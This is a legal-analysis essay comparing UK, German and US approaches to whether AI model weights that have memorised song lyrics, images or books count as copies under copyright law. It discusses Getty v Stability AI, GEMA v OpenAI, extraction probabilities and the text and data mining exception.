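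Getty's case had shrunk by the time of trial. It accepted that there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* reports that Getty also dropped its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts concerned. That left the claim of secondary infringement. Sections 22 and 23 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 make it unlawful to import, possess commercially or deal in an "article" if one knows or has reason to believe that it is an "infringing copy". Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI the key intellectual property issues* explains that, under section 27(3), an infringing copy includes an article whose making would have infringed copyright if it had happened in the United Kingdom.

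The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, agreed with Getty on several points. She rejected Stability's argument that an article must be a physical thing. She held that an electronic copy in cloud storage can be an article, because Parliament meant the Act to cover any storage medium and courts must read it in the light of later technology (paras 579–583). She cited *Austro-Mechana*, a CJEU ruling on cloud storage that the Munich court also relied on for its broad view of reproduction (Rn. 177). She found that people in the United Kingdom had downloaded Stable Diffusion, perhaps millions of times, and that these downloads were imports (para 604). She also found that Stability knew or had reason to believe that its training data came from the internet without the copyright owners' consent (para 606). The claim failed because she held that the weights were not an infringing copy.

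Getty argued that it did not need to show that the weights contained any of its pictures (para 560), only that making the model involved copying them. It relied on *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 decision in which a memory chip became an infringing copy although it held the copied data for only a fraction of a second. The judge in that case had said that an article can infringe without retaining the copy. Joanna Smith said that the chip had been an infringing copy only while it held the data, and concluded that something that has never contained a copy cannot be an infringing copy (paras 597–598). In her view, the weights of Stable Diffusion had never stored any of Getty's works and were purely the product of patterns and features learned in training (para 600).

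Much of the apparent conflict with the Munich ruling arises because the claimants tried to prove different things. Getty did not assert that the weights contained a reproduction of any of its works, and there was no evidence that the model had memorised one (para 559). GEMA's claim about the models was only that their weights contained reproductions of song lyrics. The London court was in effect asked whether a model is a copy of everything used to train it. The Munich court would also have said no, since it allows developers to transfer mere information from training texts into the weights (Rn. 202).

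The evidence also differed, though less than one might expect. Professor Brox, an expert witness, said that models like Stable Diffusion learn the statistics of patterns and do not store their training data, and this was not challenged (para 554). But the experts also agreed that the model can produce images nearly identical to training images, which they called memorised. In their agreed description, a network can use most of its weights for general patterns and some to memorise individual examples, and duplicates in the training data are presumed to be the main cause of memorisation (para 558). This is close to the factual basis of the Munich ruling and undermines OpenAI's suggestion that weights can only reflect the training set as a whole.

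Differences between British and German law explain little of why the two courts disagreed about the weights. Section 17 of the British Act defines copying as reproducing a work in any material form, including electronic storage in any medium, which is hardly narrower than the German definition. Getty's claim, however, was for secondary infringement, which requires an object that someone imports or deals in. Even if Stable Diffusion had been an infringing copy, Getty would have lost over DreamStudio, Stability's online service, because its servers were abroad and users never received the model (para 604). A secondary infringement claim over ChatGPT would face the same difficulty if the servers were outside the United Kingdom. GEMA sued for reproduction itself, and some of the servers are in Germany (Rn. 4).

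The two courts still disagree in their reasoning. Joanna Smith treated patterns and copies as alternatives, whereas the Munich court held that a pattern can be a copy if it is specific enough for the lyric to be recovered from it. She also refused to use analogies, because the parties disagreed about all of them (para 561), while the Munich judges relied on analogies to MP3 files, JPEG files and memory cards. Given Getty's concession, her statement that the weights do not store a copy is better read as a finding about Getty's pictures, although it sounds general and future defendants will no doubt quote it that way.

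Getty's appeal reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, published in the week of the hearing. Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending. If Getty maintains that it need not show that the weights contain any picture, the Court of Appeal could reverse the result without deciding whether a memorised work is a copy.

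### How much a model can hold

Brox also compared the dataset LAION-5B, which takes up about 220 terabytes, with the weights of the early versions of Stable Diffusion, which fit into a 3.44-gigabyte file (para 554). The weights are about 64,000 times smaller. The dataset has more than five billion entries, so the file has room for less than one byte per picture, too little to store the colour of a single pixel in the usual format.

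Wyczik (2025), in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, makes the corresponding argument for text. He cites an estimate by Morris and colleagues that language models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with one billion parameters could store about 450 megabytes, compared with hundreds of gigabytes or even terabytes of training text. Wyczik infers that models cannot store entire works verbatim, and that any reproduction of a fragment is probabilistic and diffuse.

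These figures show that a model cannot hold all its training data, but the Munich case was about nine songs. A 300-word lyric takes up roughly two kilobytes as plain text, so 450 megabytes could hold more than 200,000 of them, even without compression. A model needs most of its capacity for other things. Still, an average over the whole training set does not show how the model distributes that capacity, and the English experts' explanation of memorisation suggests that it does so very unevenly, in favour of duplicated material. Brox was more careful than Wyczik in saying that the weights cannot store *all* the training images.

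Citing research by Huang and colleagues, Wyczik adds that memorisation does not tie a work to a single parameter but arises from distributed representations that also depend on the model's general language abilities. This research gives OpenAI's identifiable-record argument better evidence for its premise. It suggests that a lyric is harder to locate in the weights, but does not show that the lyric is absent.

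### Copying without using the work as a work

Some scholars would say that it does not matter whether the lyrics are in the weights. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) summarises this literature. Bracha objects that people who call a model a copy look at the physical side of copying, which in his view lies outside the expression that copyright protects. Drassinower argues that a merely technical reproduction communicates nothing to anyone and so does not use the work "as a work". Sag and others want the law to exclude "non-expressive" uses, such as text mining and machine learning.

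Plagiarism checkers, for example, must copy many student essays to compare them, but nobody reads the copies for what they say. If copyright exists to give authors control over how their expression reaches an audience, these copies do not interfere with that control. By the same reasoning, "Männer" in the weights of GPT-4 harms nobody until the chatbot displays it to someone, and the law can then deal with the display. On this view, a developer would not be liable for a model that never leaves its own servers. OpenAI made a related point in Munich when it compared the analysis of texts in training to a person's enjoyment of a work, which requires no permission (Rn. 99).

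EU law gives this view some support. In the 2019 *Metall auf Metall* case, about a two-second sample from a Kraftwerk recording, the CJEU held that a musician who alters a sample until listeners cannot recognise it does not reproduce the recording. The Munich court itself accepted that copyright does not control the automated analysis of texts, and that copies made only for such analysis do not harm authors' interests (Rn. 194–195).

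But Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive does not require a copy to communicate anything to anyone, and the EU legislature dealt with copying for non-expressive purposes through exceptions. If such copying were not reproduction, there would have been little point in a text and data mining exception, let alone one that lets rightholders opt out. The Kraftwerk case does not change this, because it depended on what people can recognise when they hear the music, and people can recognise the songs when they read the chatbot's answers.

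The argument also fits memorised lyrics badly on its own terms. Counting how often German songs mention the night is a non-expressive use because it extracts a fact about the texts. But GPT-4 retained the order of the words in the chorus of "36 Grad". That order is what the lyricists created, and the chatbot supplied it to someone who wanted to read the song. Bracha could reply that only the supply infringes, and that anything that happened in the model beforehand was preparation. This is a coherent proposal for what reproduction ought to mean, and it has the advantage of not depending on how weights work. But a German court would need a basis for it in the directive.

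### Whether extraction proves that there is a copy

Haviv and colleagues, computer scientists and legal scholars in Israel, are mainly concerned with proof. They argue that memorisation is relevant to copying but neither necessary nor sufficient to establish infringement. Their analysis focuses on American law, which defines a copy as a material object from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, directly or with a machine. The German definition is similar enough that their argument is worth testing on the facts of the Munich case.

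Mathematicians working in learning theory have proved that for some tasks a model must retain information about its training examples to learn well. Some of these proofs show that information remains but not which information, so they don't establish whether the model retains a lyricist's expression or only facts. Others show that someone could recover nearly all the data, but only if they already know a good deal about that kind of data.

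The paper gives the example of an encrypted PDF. If everyone has lost the key, the file arguably is no longer a copy of the document, although it contains as much information as before. For Haviv and colleagues, the test is whether a neutral tool can recover the work. A PDF reader is neutral because it works the same way on every file and adds nothing to the content. They do not regard extraction from a model as neutral. Researchers who obtained passages of *The Great Gatsby* from language models had prompted them with other passages from the book. Getty obtained pictures with its watermark by imitating the grammar and structure of its own captions.

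They also mention experiments in which software reconstructs what a person is looking at from a brain scan. The software has learned from many natural images and fills in whatever the scan leaves unclear. A convincing reconstruction shows that the scan contains some information about the image, but not that the brain contains a copy of the image.

Extraction can mislead in two ways. The text may come from the prompt, or the model may have filled gaps using its general knowledge. Anyone who relies on extraction should have to rule out both, and Haviv and colleagues reasonably ask researchers to report what they knew beforehand. They also suggest asking whether the similarity persists across different prompts, and whether a similar output would have arisen without access to the original.

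GEMA's evidence meets these standards fairly well. Its lawyers varied their prompts but never supplied the lyrics, and general knowledge of German is unlikely to produce the whole chorus of "36 Grad". The encrypted file would probably fail the German test too if nobody could ever open it, because nobody could then perceive the work, even indirectly. ChatGPT's users, however, can retrieve the lyrics by prompting it.

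Their hard disk comparison also works against them. They liken a model to a disk from which someone has deleted a file that an expert could still reconstruct with prior knowledge and a lot of effort. On many disks, deleting a file only removes its entry from the directory. The data stay until something overwrites them, and ordinary recovery software can restore the file without knowing what was in it, so it would be odd to say that such a disk contains no copy.

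Haviv and colleagues also draw on American cases about volition, meaning the deliberate act that makes someone the copier. In *Cablevision*, the court held that subscribers made the recordings on a cable company's remote video recorders because they pressed the button. In *Netcom*, the court did not hold an internet provider directly liable for temporary copies that its system made automatically. Haviv and colleagues conclude that a model only holds data from which a user could, with some effort, make an infringing copy. But the recordings in *Cablevision* existed, and the dispute was about who had made them. Any copy in a model's weights is made when the developer trains the model, before any user enters a prompt, regardless of who is responsible for the output.

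Their main opponents are Cooper and Grimmelmann, whose essay "The Files are in the Computer" (2025) the Munich court also used. As quoted by Haviv and colleagues, Cooper and Grimmelmann consider a model to have memorised a piece of training data if one can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece from the model. Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude that the model is then a copy of the data in the copyright-law sense.

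This definition is a good answer to OpenAI's pleadings. It does not depend on where in the weights the text is, so it applies even if nobody can isolate a record. Calling the contents patterns does not help OpenAI either, because a pattern from which one can reconstruct "Über den Wolken" and no other song is as specific as the song. The definition still excludes style and general knowledge, since neither amounts to a substantial portion of one particular text. The Munich court cited the essay only on the facts (Rn. 169, 175), and its own definition, a complete adoption of the training data, is stricter as worded.

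The definition, as quoted, does not specify how much the person doing the reconstructing may contribute. Haviv and colleagues are right that little follows when a researcher enters most of a page and the model supplies the last few words, but Cooper and Grimmelmann have the stronger argument when a user enters a title and the model supplies the chorus. The disagreement is narrower than the titles of the two works suggest, because Haviv and colleagues accept that some models contain copies. Their example is the nearest-neighbour algorithm, which classifies a new item by comparing it with stored training examples, so its parameters are the data. Since a model can be a copy in principle, whether any other model is one depends on the evidence.

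Their claim that memorisation is not necessary for infringement is correct but does not help OpenAI. An image generator can produce a recognisable Super Mario in a pose that no training picture shows, and this may infringe copyright in the character even though a test for memorised pictures would miss it. That is a good reason to examine outputs as well as weights, but not to treat a memorised lyric as harmless.

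### Memorisation as an accident

Wyczik reads the Munich judgment as holding that the mere possibility of reconstructing a work is enough for reproduction, even if the model contains no physical copy. But the court found that the lyrics were physically fixed in the parameters (Rn. 182), though it inferred this from the outputs. He also thinks the court relied on too little text, such as the 25-word chorus, and that courts should demand systematic evidence: repeated extraction, long sequences, measured probabilities and an assessment of economic harm. Measured probabilities would have made GEMA's case stronger. Economic harm can be relevant to damages and to whether an exception applies, but the reproduction right does not depend on it.

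Wyczik's most original suggestion for the appeal is to rely on the exception for incidental inclusion. Article 5(3)(i) of the InfoSoc Directive lets member states permit the incidental inclusion of a work in "other material", and section 57 of the German Act permits the reproduction of a work that is an insignificant accessory to the actual subject. OpenAI argued that the nine lyrics were insignificant beside the whole training dataset (Rn. 101). The court answered that the provision presupposes a main work and that OpenAI had not explained why a dataset would be one (Rn. 215). Wyczik points out that the directive does not require the other material to be a work, and that its French and German versions confirm this. He also applies the argument to the model, whose purpose is to generalise, rather than to the dataset, as OpenAI had done.

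He seems to be right on the wording of the directive, and the court's reason is vulnerable on appeal. But member states do not have to adopt this exception at all, so the German provision may be narrower. In the furniture catalogue case that the Munich court cited, a painting appeared in the background of a product photograph, and the BGH asked whether an average viewer would notice if someone removed or replaced it. Nobody who looks at GPT-4 as a whole would notice nine missing songs, but a user who asks for "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" would notice at once. The parties also disagreed about how common memorisation is. OpenAI called regurgitation a "rare bug" (Rn. 219), while GEMA said that memorisation affects at least 1 per cent of the training data (Rn. 70).

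The exception for incidental inclusion also fits poorly with the view that weights hold only patterns, because it presupposes that the model contains a reproduction of the work. OpenAI could plead the exception in the alternative, but if it won on this ground, the Munich court's finding of a reproduction would stand.

Wyczik does not deny that weights could be a copy. He proposes that a copy exists only when people can perceive it through normal use of the medium, and admits that this does not solve the whole problem. His proposal resembles Lemley and Cooper's test, which depends on how easily the text can be extracted. Wyczik's test would exclude a passage that the model produces only after a researcher pastes in the preceding page. It would probably not exclude the Munich lyrics, because asking a chatbot for a song's words is a normal way to use it.

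## The middle view: a copy exists only where the text is easy to extract

A third position, between the Munich ruling and OpenAI's denial, is that weights contain a copy of a text only if the text is easy to extract. Lemley and Cooper (2026) develop this position for American law in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*. Mark Lemley is a law professor at Stanford who has represented defendants in AI copyright cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026. A. Feder Cooper is a computer scientist at Yale who co-wrote "The Files are in the Computer", the essay the Munich court used.

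They argue that the US Copyright Act does not settle whether weights are a copy. They predict that courts will find a copy only where the work is easy to extract, a result they call unsatisfying as policy. They would prefer the law to depend on a model's outputs, not its weights.

They mostly agree with GEMA about the technology. They accept that nobody can say which weights hold a particular text, but they attribute this to gaps in the science rather than to the text's absence. They also respond to Haviv and colleagues, who compared extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan. They point out that a second system produces the picture in the scanning experiments, whereas in extraction the model under study generates the text itself. The prompt affects whether the model outputs memorised text, but not whether training put that text into the weights.

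### What the US statute requires

Section 106 of the US Copyright Act gives the copyright owner the right to reproduce a work "in copies". Under section 101, a copy must be a material object in which the work is fixed stably enough for people to perceive, reproduce or otherwise communicate it, with a machine if necessary, for more than a "transitory duration".

Lemley and Cooper point out a flaw in these provisions. Under section 101, a work is fixed only when someone embodies it "by or under the authority of the author". Read literally, this wording means that a pirated DVD is not a copy, because the author never authorised it, so nobody could ever infringe by copying. Courts have ignored the problem, and Lemley and Cooper expect that to continue. They raise it to show that courts cannot decide the status of weights from the plain meaning of the statute, and may have to consider policy and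 purpose.

That inference is a little hasty. The flaw concerns who authorised the copy, so it gives no reason to disregard what the section says about stability and machines. They go on to apply those words themselves. They say that the work must actually be stored, in whatever form, and that the potential to generate it is not enough. Weights could therefore fix a work if people can "reliably" perceive or reproduce it from them. The rest of their test depends on the word "reliably", which is not in the statute.

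The U.S. Copyright Office's pre-publication report of May 2025, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3 Generative AI Training*, did not require that the text be easy to extract. The Office reasoned that weights are fixed because they are numbers that stay the same unless someone trains the model further, and that software can generate and display the memorised works. It concluded that if a model outputs a close match to a training example and the prompt did not supply the expression, the example must exist in some form in the weights. One image generator, given only the name Ann Graham Lotz, produced a near-identical version of a portrait from its training data. The Office saw "a strong argument" that copying such weights reproduces the memorised works, even when the person copying them had no part in the training. It limited this argument to models that have retained substantial protected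 expression.

The Office did consider ease of access, but under fair use, saying that how often models memorise content and people's ability to reach that content may matter. Its reports do not bind the courts, and Lemley and Cooper object that it cited no cases for its view of fixation.

### What American courts have decided

The first American claimants mostly argued that a model is a derivative work, a work based on an earlier one, such as a translation or a film version. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023), authors alleged that Meta's LLaMA models infringed because the models could not function without the expressive information taken from the authors' books. Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called this "nonsensical" in a November 2023 order, well before his ruling on fair use in the same case.

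A derivative work, like a copy, must be substantially similar to the protected expression in the original, so a model does not qualify merely because a developer used a book to train it. But the order offers little guidance on memorised text because, as the U.S. Copyright Office notes, the complaint did not allege that the models could output copies of the books.

*Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024) came closer to the question. A group of artists claimed that Stable Diffusion contained "compressed copies" of their pictures. Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed this claim in October 2023, but let them amend it and told them to explain what a compressed copy was. The artists then cited research on extraction and a remark by Stability's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte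 file that could "recreate" any of them. A file that size holds too little per picture for this to be literally true, but the artists needed only a plausible allegation. In August 2024, the court allowed their claim that Stability induces infringement by distributing the model to proceed.

According to the law journal NYU JIPEL, Orrick also found it plausible that the model itself is an infringing copy, and left whether the pictures are in the model in some form to be decided at summary judgment. Lemley and Cooper correctly cite his 2023 dismissal as a rejection of the derivative-work theory, but his later order is more favourable to claimants and more relevant to memorisation.

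Neither judge decided whether weights that have memorised a work are a copy of it. Lemley and Cooper write that no US court has yet confronted the issue, and none appears to have done so by early December 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the Third Circuit ruled against a defunct legal research company in a dispute over Westlaw content, but stressed that this was not a generative AI case.

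The nearest American counterpart to GEMA's case is Concord v Anthropic, which is also about lyrics. In March 2026 the music publishers asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and through Claude's outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic wants a ruling of fair use and non-infringement. A hearing on 21 October ended without a decision, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). At a later hearing, Lee called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. She may be able to rule on the training copies and the outputs without deciding whether Claude's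 weights contain any of the lyrics.

### Gardens, video games and a word processor

With no ruling on the point, Lemley and Cooper look for earlier cases about things that do not produce the same result every time. A compiled program always does what its source code prescribes, but a model given the same prompt twice may produce a lyric one time and something else the next.

One such case is *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), in which a federal appeals court held that a garden could not have copyright because it is always growing and changing and so is not fixed. The dispute was over whether the garden qualified for protection, but the Act uses the same definition of fixation for infringing copies. The article argues that the court went too far, since the planting plan and the gardener's care largely determine how a garden turns out. If that is right, a work can be fixed even though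 its appearance varies somewhat, which helps rightholders.

Video games also vary each time they are played, but courts in the early 1980s held that their sights and sounds were fixed because much of the sequence stays the same whatever the player does. In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), a company sold files containing new levels for an existing game. The court found infringement even though the files contained none of the game's artwork, only instructions for combining images that the game already stored.

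GEMA's supporters might like this case because it treats a set of instructions as infringing, but Lemley and Cooper see two differences. The game stored the images in an ordinary, fixed form, and the infringement was in what appeared on the screen, so no one needed to ask whether the new levels had been "in" the game beforehand.

They also consider *No Man's Sky*, a space game that generates planets by algorithm when a player arrives. They expect a court to say that planets nobody has visited are not yet fixed in the game. The example may support them less than they think, because the game always calculates its planets from the same starting number, so every player who flies to the same place finds the same landscape. An unvisited planet would therefore probably pass a test of reliable retrieval.

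Their best comparison is Microsoft Word. It has every letter and punctuation mark needed to write the *Harry Potter* novels, but nobody says it contains them, because a user would have to type them in. A user needs only a stored file's name, by contrast, to open it. The important difference is how much of the text the user has to supply, which also separated GEMA's questions from OpenAI's riddle.

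### A worked example

Language models fall between the file and the word processor. Lemley and Cooper place the first *Harry Potter* novel near the file. Given 50 tokens from anywhere in the book, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has a more than 95 per cent chance of producing exactly the next 50. They think a court would probably find a copy of the book in the model, or at least "near-perfect blueprints" for one. They place Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* near the word processor. The same model does not reproduce that novel, although Meta trained it on the book. As far as current methods can tell, they say, the model contains no copy of it in any meaningful legal sense.

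Lemley's view seems to have developed. In The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (January 2026), he was unsure whether a model contains a copy of a book or instructions for creating one on request. According to the article, instructions can amount to a copy if they work reliably enough.

The difficult cases are works that a model outputs only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. Some invented numbers show how they arise. Take a passage of 35 tokens, and assume that the model gives each correct token the same probability p. If the software samples its tokens, the chance of getting the whole passage in one try is p³⁵, and the chance of getting it at least once in n independent tries is

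1 − (1 − p³⁵)ⁿ

The figures below are illustrative and do not come from measurements of any model.

| Probability of each correct token | Whole passage in one try | At least one full copy in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 70% | almost certain |
| 0.9 | 2.5% | 92% |
| 0.82 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 3 in 100 billion | 3 in 1 billion |

A fairly small drop in the token probability, from 0.99 to 0.9, means that a passage that usually appeared will appear once in 40 tries. Someone who tries 100 times will still very probably get it, which would take an afternoon by hand and far less time with a script. At 0.5, no feasible number of tries is likely to produce the passage.

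### Where "easy" begins

Lemley and Cooper do not say how many attempts are too many for a text to count as a copy. They doubt that there is a copy when a text takes thousands of attempts to extract, and they say that users are unlikely to try 1,000 times for something they can find elsewhere. Their view therefore does not settle the second row of the table, where many real lyrics probably fall.

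Any numerical threshold would also depend on choices unrelated to the content of the weights, such as the length of the passage. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, the chance of an exact match is 35 per cent for 10 tokens but about one in 38,000 for 100. A court would have to decide how much text the model must produce and whether a misplaced comma counts as a failure. According to the article, many apparent failures to extract a passage are nearly verbatim copies of it.

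The temperature setting matters even more. Suppose that each correct token has a probability of 90 per cent and a single alternative has the other 10. If the operator lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.5, the probability of each correct token rises to 98.8 per cent, and the chance of producing the whole passage rises from 2.5 to 65 per cent. At a temperature of zero, the software produces the passage every time. This would be true even if each correct token had a probability of only 51 per cent, although sampling at a temperature of 1 would then produce the passage only about six times in 100 billion attempts.

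Lemley and Cooper partly allow for this. They explain that a passage with a sampling probability of only 0.1 per cent may still be the model's most likely continuation. Beam search, which follows several promising continuations at once and looks for the most probable overall, will then often find it. Lemley and Cooper think such texts can be copies too, so only those that deterministic methods miss remain doubtful. This makes their test less arbitrary for models like Llama, whose users can download the weights and choose any method. ChatGPT users have to use OpenAI's settings, so the same text could be easy for the company's engineers to extract but hard for its customers.

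A judge applying this view must also decide how much of the text a prompt may contain. The 95 per cent figure for *Harry Potter* assumes that the user enters 50 tokens of the book, whereas GEMA's lawyers entered none of the lyrics. The prompt hardly matters when a short opening passage yields a whole novel, but 50 tokens of a song may be most of a verse. Allowing such prompts would make lyrics easier to extract, but the output would be weaker evidence that the model had memorised them.

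Lemley and Cooper's argument leaves a deeper uncertainty about whether ease of extraction is evidence of a copy or part of what makes something a copy. At one point they call it evidence that the work is latent in the model, but they conclude that a model contains a copy "if, and only if," someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. If ease is only evidence, one success in 1,000 tries is already very good evidence, because the highest probability Cooper and his co-authors found for text that a model could not have seen in training was about one in ten quadrillion. If ease is part of what makes something a copy, a model's legal status can change when a researcher publishes a better extraction method, even though the model's weights are the same. Lemley and Cooper accept that the answer will vary with the state of extraction research. That is reasonable if ease is evidence,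 but it is a strange way to decide what a model stores.

They make ease of extraction part of the definition because of the other 999 outputs. If the model stores the one output that matches the book, they argue, it would seem to store the 999 that don't, and then it holds more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. On this view, the model holds a set of ingredients, and the copy exists only once someone combines them.

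The comparison of a model to flour and eggs, which can make many different cakes, has some force against the idea that everything a model might output is already inside it. But flour and eggs do not make one cake far more likely than any other, whereas a model can make one text far more likely than any other. The matching text may have a probability of one in 1,000 while each alternative has a probability of one in 100 million. The model is then 100,000 times more likely to produce the real text than any single alternative.

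The information measure used earlier for the "Atemlos" chorus leads to the same conclusion. Specifying the 35-token passage takes about 55 bits with a model that was trained on the language but not the song and gives each correct token a one-in-three chance. It takes only about 5 bits with a model that produces the passage once in 40 tries, and about 10 with one that produces it once in 1,000. In that last case the weights supply about 45 of the 55 bits, though Lemley and Cooper would doubt that there is a copy if deterministic methods failed to extract the passage. The measure does not provide a threshold for what counts as a copy. Courts could still set one, since they routinely decide how much similarity is too much, but they would have to justify it on policy grounds.

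### Comparison with the Munich test

The Munich court also relied on the fact that the lyrics could be retrieved, and it would probably agree with Lemley and Cooper about most of the nine. GEMA extracted them with a few short questions, and under the article's approach a model can infringe by containing a non-trivial part of a work. "Männer", with 15 matching words, would be the most doubtful. An American judge applying the test would also want to know how often GEMA's prompts had failed, which the judgment does not report.

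The two approaches differ on text that is hard to extract. The Munich court said that such text can still be a copy (Rn. 189), so a lyric that the model outputs once in 1,000 tries could count as one if the claimant can prove that it is in the weights. If a higher court rejected that remark, German law would be close to the American proposal.

The Munich position is a more consistent account of storage, but it is harsher on developers in Germany than it would be in the United States, where a judge who finds a copy can still excuse it as fair use. EU law has a closed list of exceptions instead of a general defence, and LG München I found that none applied. Developers therefore have less need of the narrower definition in the United States, where it comes from.

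### What follows if the weights contain a copy

If a court found that the weights contain a copy, the model itself would be infringing, even if nobody ever saw the text. Lemley and Cooper explain that an object counts as a copy under the US statute if people can reproduce the work from it, and that courts have mostly refused to require that a copy communicate anything to anyone. Bracha's theory faces the same objection in EU law.

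Anyone who duplicates the model would then duplicate the work. This would most burden companies that publish their weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs on servers they control, but each download of a Llama model would make a new copy of every work it has memorised. The U.S. Copyright Office cites more than six million downloads of one Llama 3 version in one month. According to the article, there is no policy reason to treat open models as worse, but applying the law strictly has that result.

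Remedies could include destroying the model, which the New York Times has requested in its suit against Microsoft and OpenAI. Removing only the memorised works would be difficult. OpenAI has doubts about making a model unlearn a text, and the article raises the same doubts and adds that trying can damage the model's other abilities. Developers also can't easily buy licences for only the memorised works, because they would first have to find them. Cooper and colleagues needed more than a year of computing time on graphics processors to test about 0.1 per cent of the roughly 200,000 books in Books3.

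Two defences might soften these results. American courts disregard *de minimis* copying, which usually means copying a very small amount but sometimes means copying that nobody would notice, such as a picture briefly visible in the background of a film. Lemley and Cooper suggest extending this to memorised text that users cannot extract in practice, because the probability is low or a filter blocks it. The idea resembles Wyczik's use of incidental inclusion and has a similar weakness, since a text that people can retrieve by asking for it is not like a picture in the background. Lemley and Cooper also cite an empirical study which found that *de minimis* arguments usually fail.

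Fair use looks more promising. In 2025 two federal judges in California held that training language models was fair use on the facts before them, and many of their reasons could apply to a copy that only influences how the model writes new text. However, a company sells access to the model but not to its training data, and commercial use has counted more heavily against fair use since the Supreme Court's 2023 Warhol decision.

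### How they would change the law

Lemley and Cooper would prefer a statute that covers only copies that reach people. They suggest deleting "reproduced" from the phrase "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated" in section 101, which they think would exclude the weights but still cover outputs. They don't recommend asking Congress for this now, because they fear lobbying would produce something worse.

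The Munich judgment gives reason to doubt that the deletion would be enough. The German definition already lacks the word, and the court still found a copy. After the deletion, section 101 would likewise still cover works that people can perceive with the aid of a machine. To exclude the weights, Congress would have to require that someone has actually perceived the work, or at least received it.

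Courts could instead reach this result by interpretation. In *Cablevision*, the court held that data held in a buffer for no more than 1.2 seconds was not fixed. Lemley and Cooper read the buffer cases as resting on a wider principle, that a brief intermediate step towards delivering a work should not count as a copy if nobody can perceive or use it. They would extend this principle to text in the weights that never reaches anyone. They admit that this goes beyond current law. The obvious difficulty is that a buffer empties within seconds, while a company can keep a model's weights for years.

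## Whether training itself is the infringing act

A company can keep a model's weights for years, which also counted against OpenAI's main defence in Munich, the text and data mining exception. OpenAI argued that the exception covered any copies of the lyrics in the weights, because they resulted from lawful training (Rn. 99). GEMA replied that copies in a model serve no further analysis, and that the exception never justifies permanent copies (Rn. 55). LG München I agreed with OpenAI that the exception applies to AI training, but with GEMA that it does not apply to memorised lyrics. These findings are compatible because the exception permits only particular copies, and a developer makes several kinds when building a model.

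### Which copies the exception permits

Text and data mining looks for information such as patterns, trends and correlations, and the court held that this analysis affects no exclusive right (Rn. 194). Preparing for the analysis requires downloading the texts, converting them into a suitable format and holding them in working memory. These steps can create copies, which the text and data mining exception permits (Rn. 195). The court explained that such copies serve only the later analysis and do not harm the author's interest in exploiting the work, which is why the law gives authors no payment for them.

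The court found that the text and data mining exception in section 44b can cover the copies OpenAI made when it assembled its training data, provided that rightholders had not opted out. It accepted OpenAI's point that the EU legislature knew data was being used to train AI, because the European Commission had discussed this in a 2018 communication (Rn. 197). Even if the legislature had not known, recital 18 of the DSM Directive says that text and data mining should help to develop new applications and technologies. The German government's explanation of section 44b also mentions machine learning by name (Rn. 199).

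According to the court, the information a developer may transfer into the weights includes grammar and meaning as well as an author's choice of words, range of expression and use of repetition (Rn. 202). This is generous to developers, since it lets a model learn a good deal about how a particular lyricist writes.

### Why memorised lyrics fall outside it

Article 4 of the DSM Directive permits copies made "for the purposes of text and data mining", so the court asked what each copy was for (Rn. 206). A downloaded file of "Bochum" exists so that software can analyse it, but the copy in GPT-4's weights is left over from that analysis, and nobody analyses it again. OpenAI's statement that it did not design its models to regenerate training data supported the conclusion that the copies in the weights were not made for mining, because it implied that OpenAI had made them by accident (Rn. 211).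 The court added that Article 4 would not have covered deliberate copies either.

The court could also have relied on the wording of section 44b, which requires anyone who mines texts to delete the copies once they are no longer needed for the mining. OpenAI said that any copies in a model last only as long as the model is in operation (Rn. 99), but a model in operation is used to answer users' questions, not to analyse the lyrics. If, as OpenAI said, nobody can make a model unlearn a text, OpenAI could meet the duty only by deleting the whole model. A lyric memorised halfway through training might still count as part of the mining process, because training continues from those weights, but GEMA's claim concerned finished models that the public was using.

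Since the wording did not help OpenAI, the court considered applying the exception by analogy (Rn. 208). A court may extend a rule to a case outside its wording if the legislature left a gap by mistake and the interests at stake are comparable. The court was willing to assume a gap, because the legislature may not have known about memorisation. But it found the interests too different. The exception deals with copies that do not endanger the author's income, whereas lasting copies in a model do, and the exception provides no payment to compensate authors. The court also pointed out that an analogy would make authors bear the whole risk of memorisation, even though that risk comes entirely from the companies that run the models.

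The argument about risk is stronger than the argument about harm. OpenAI chooses its training data and can remove duplicates, while Reinhard Mey cannot stop a model from memorising "Über den Wolken". The argument about harm rests partly on recital 17, which says that the exception causes rightholders only minimal harm because it is limited to research organisations. That reasoning fits the research exception in Article 3 better than the commercial one in Article 4. For commercial mining, the directive protects authors mainly by letting them opt out. OpenAI could argue on appeal that the legislature accepted more harm from commercial mining than the Munich court supposed. It would still have to explain how the copy in the model was made for the purposes of analysis when nobody analyses it.

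### The LAION case and the research exception

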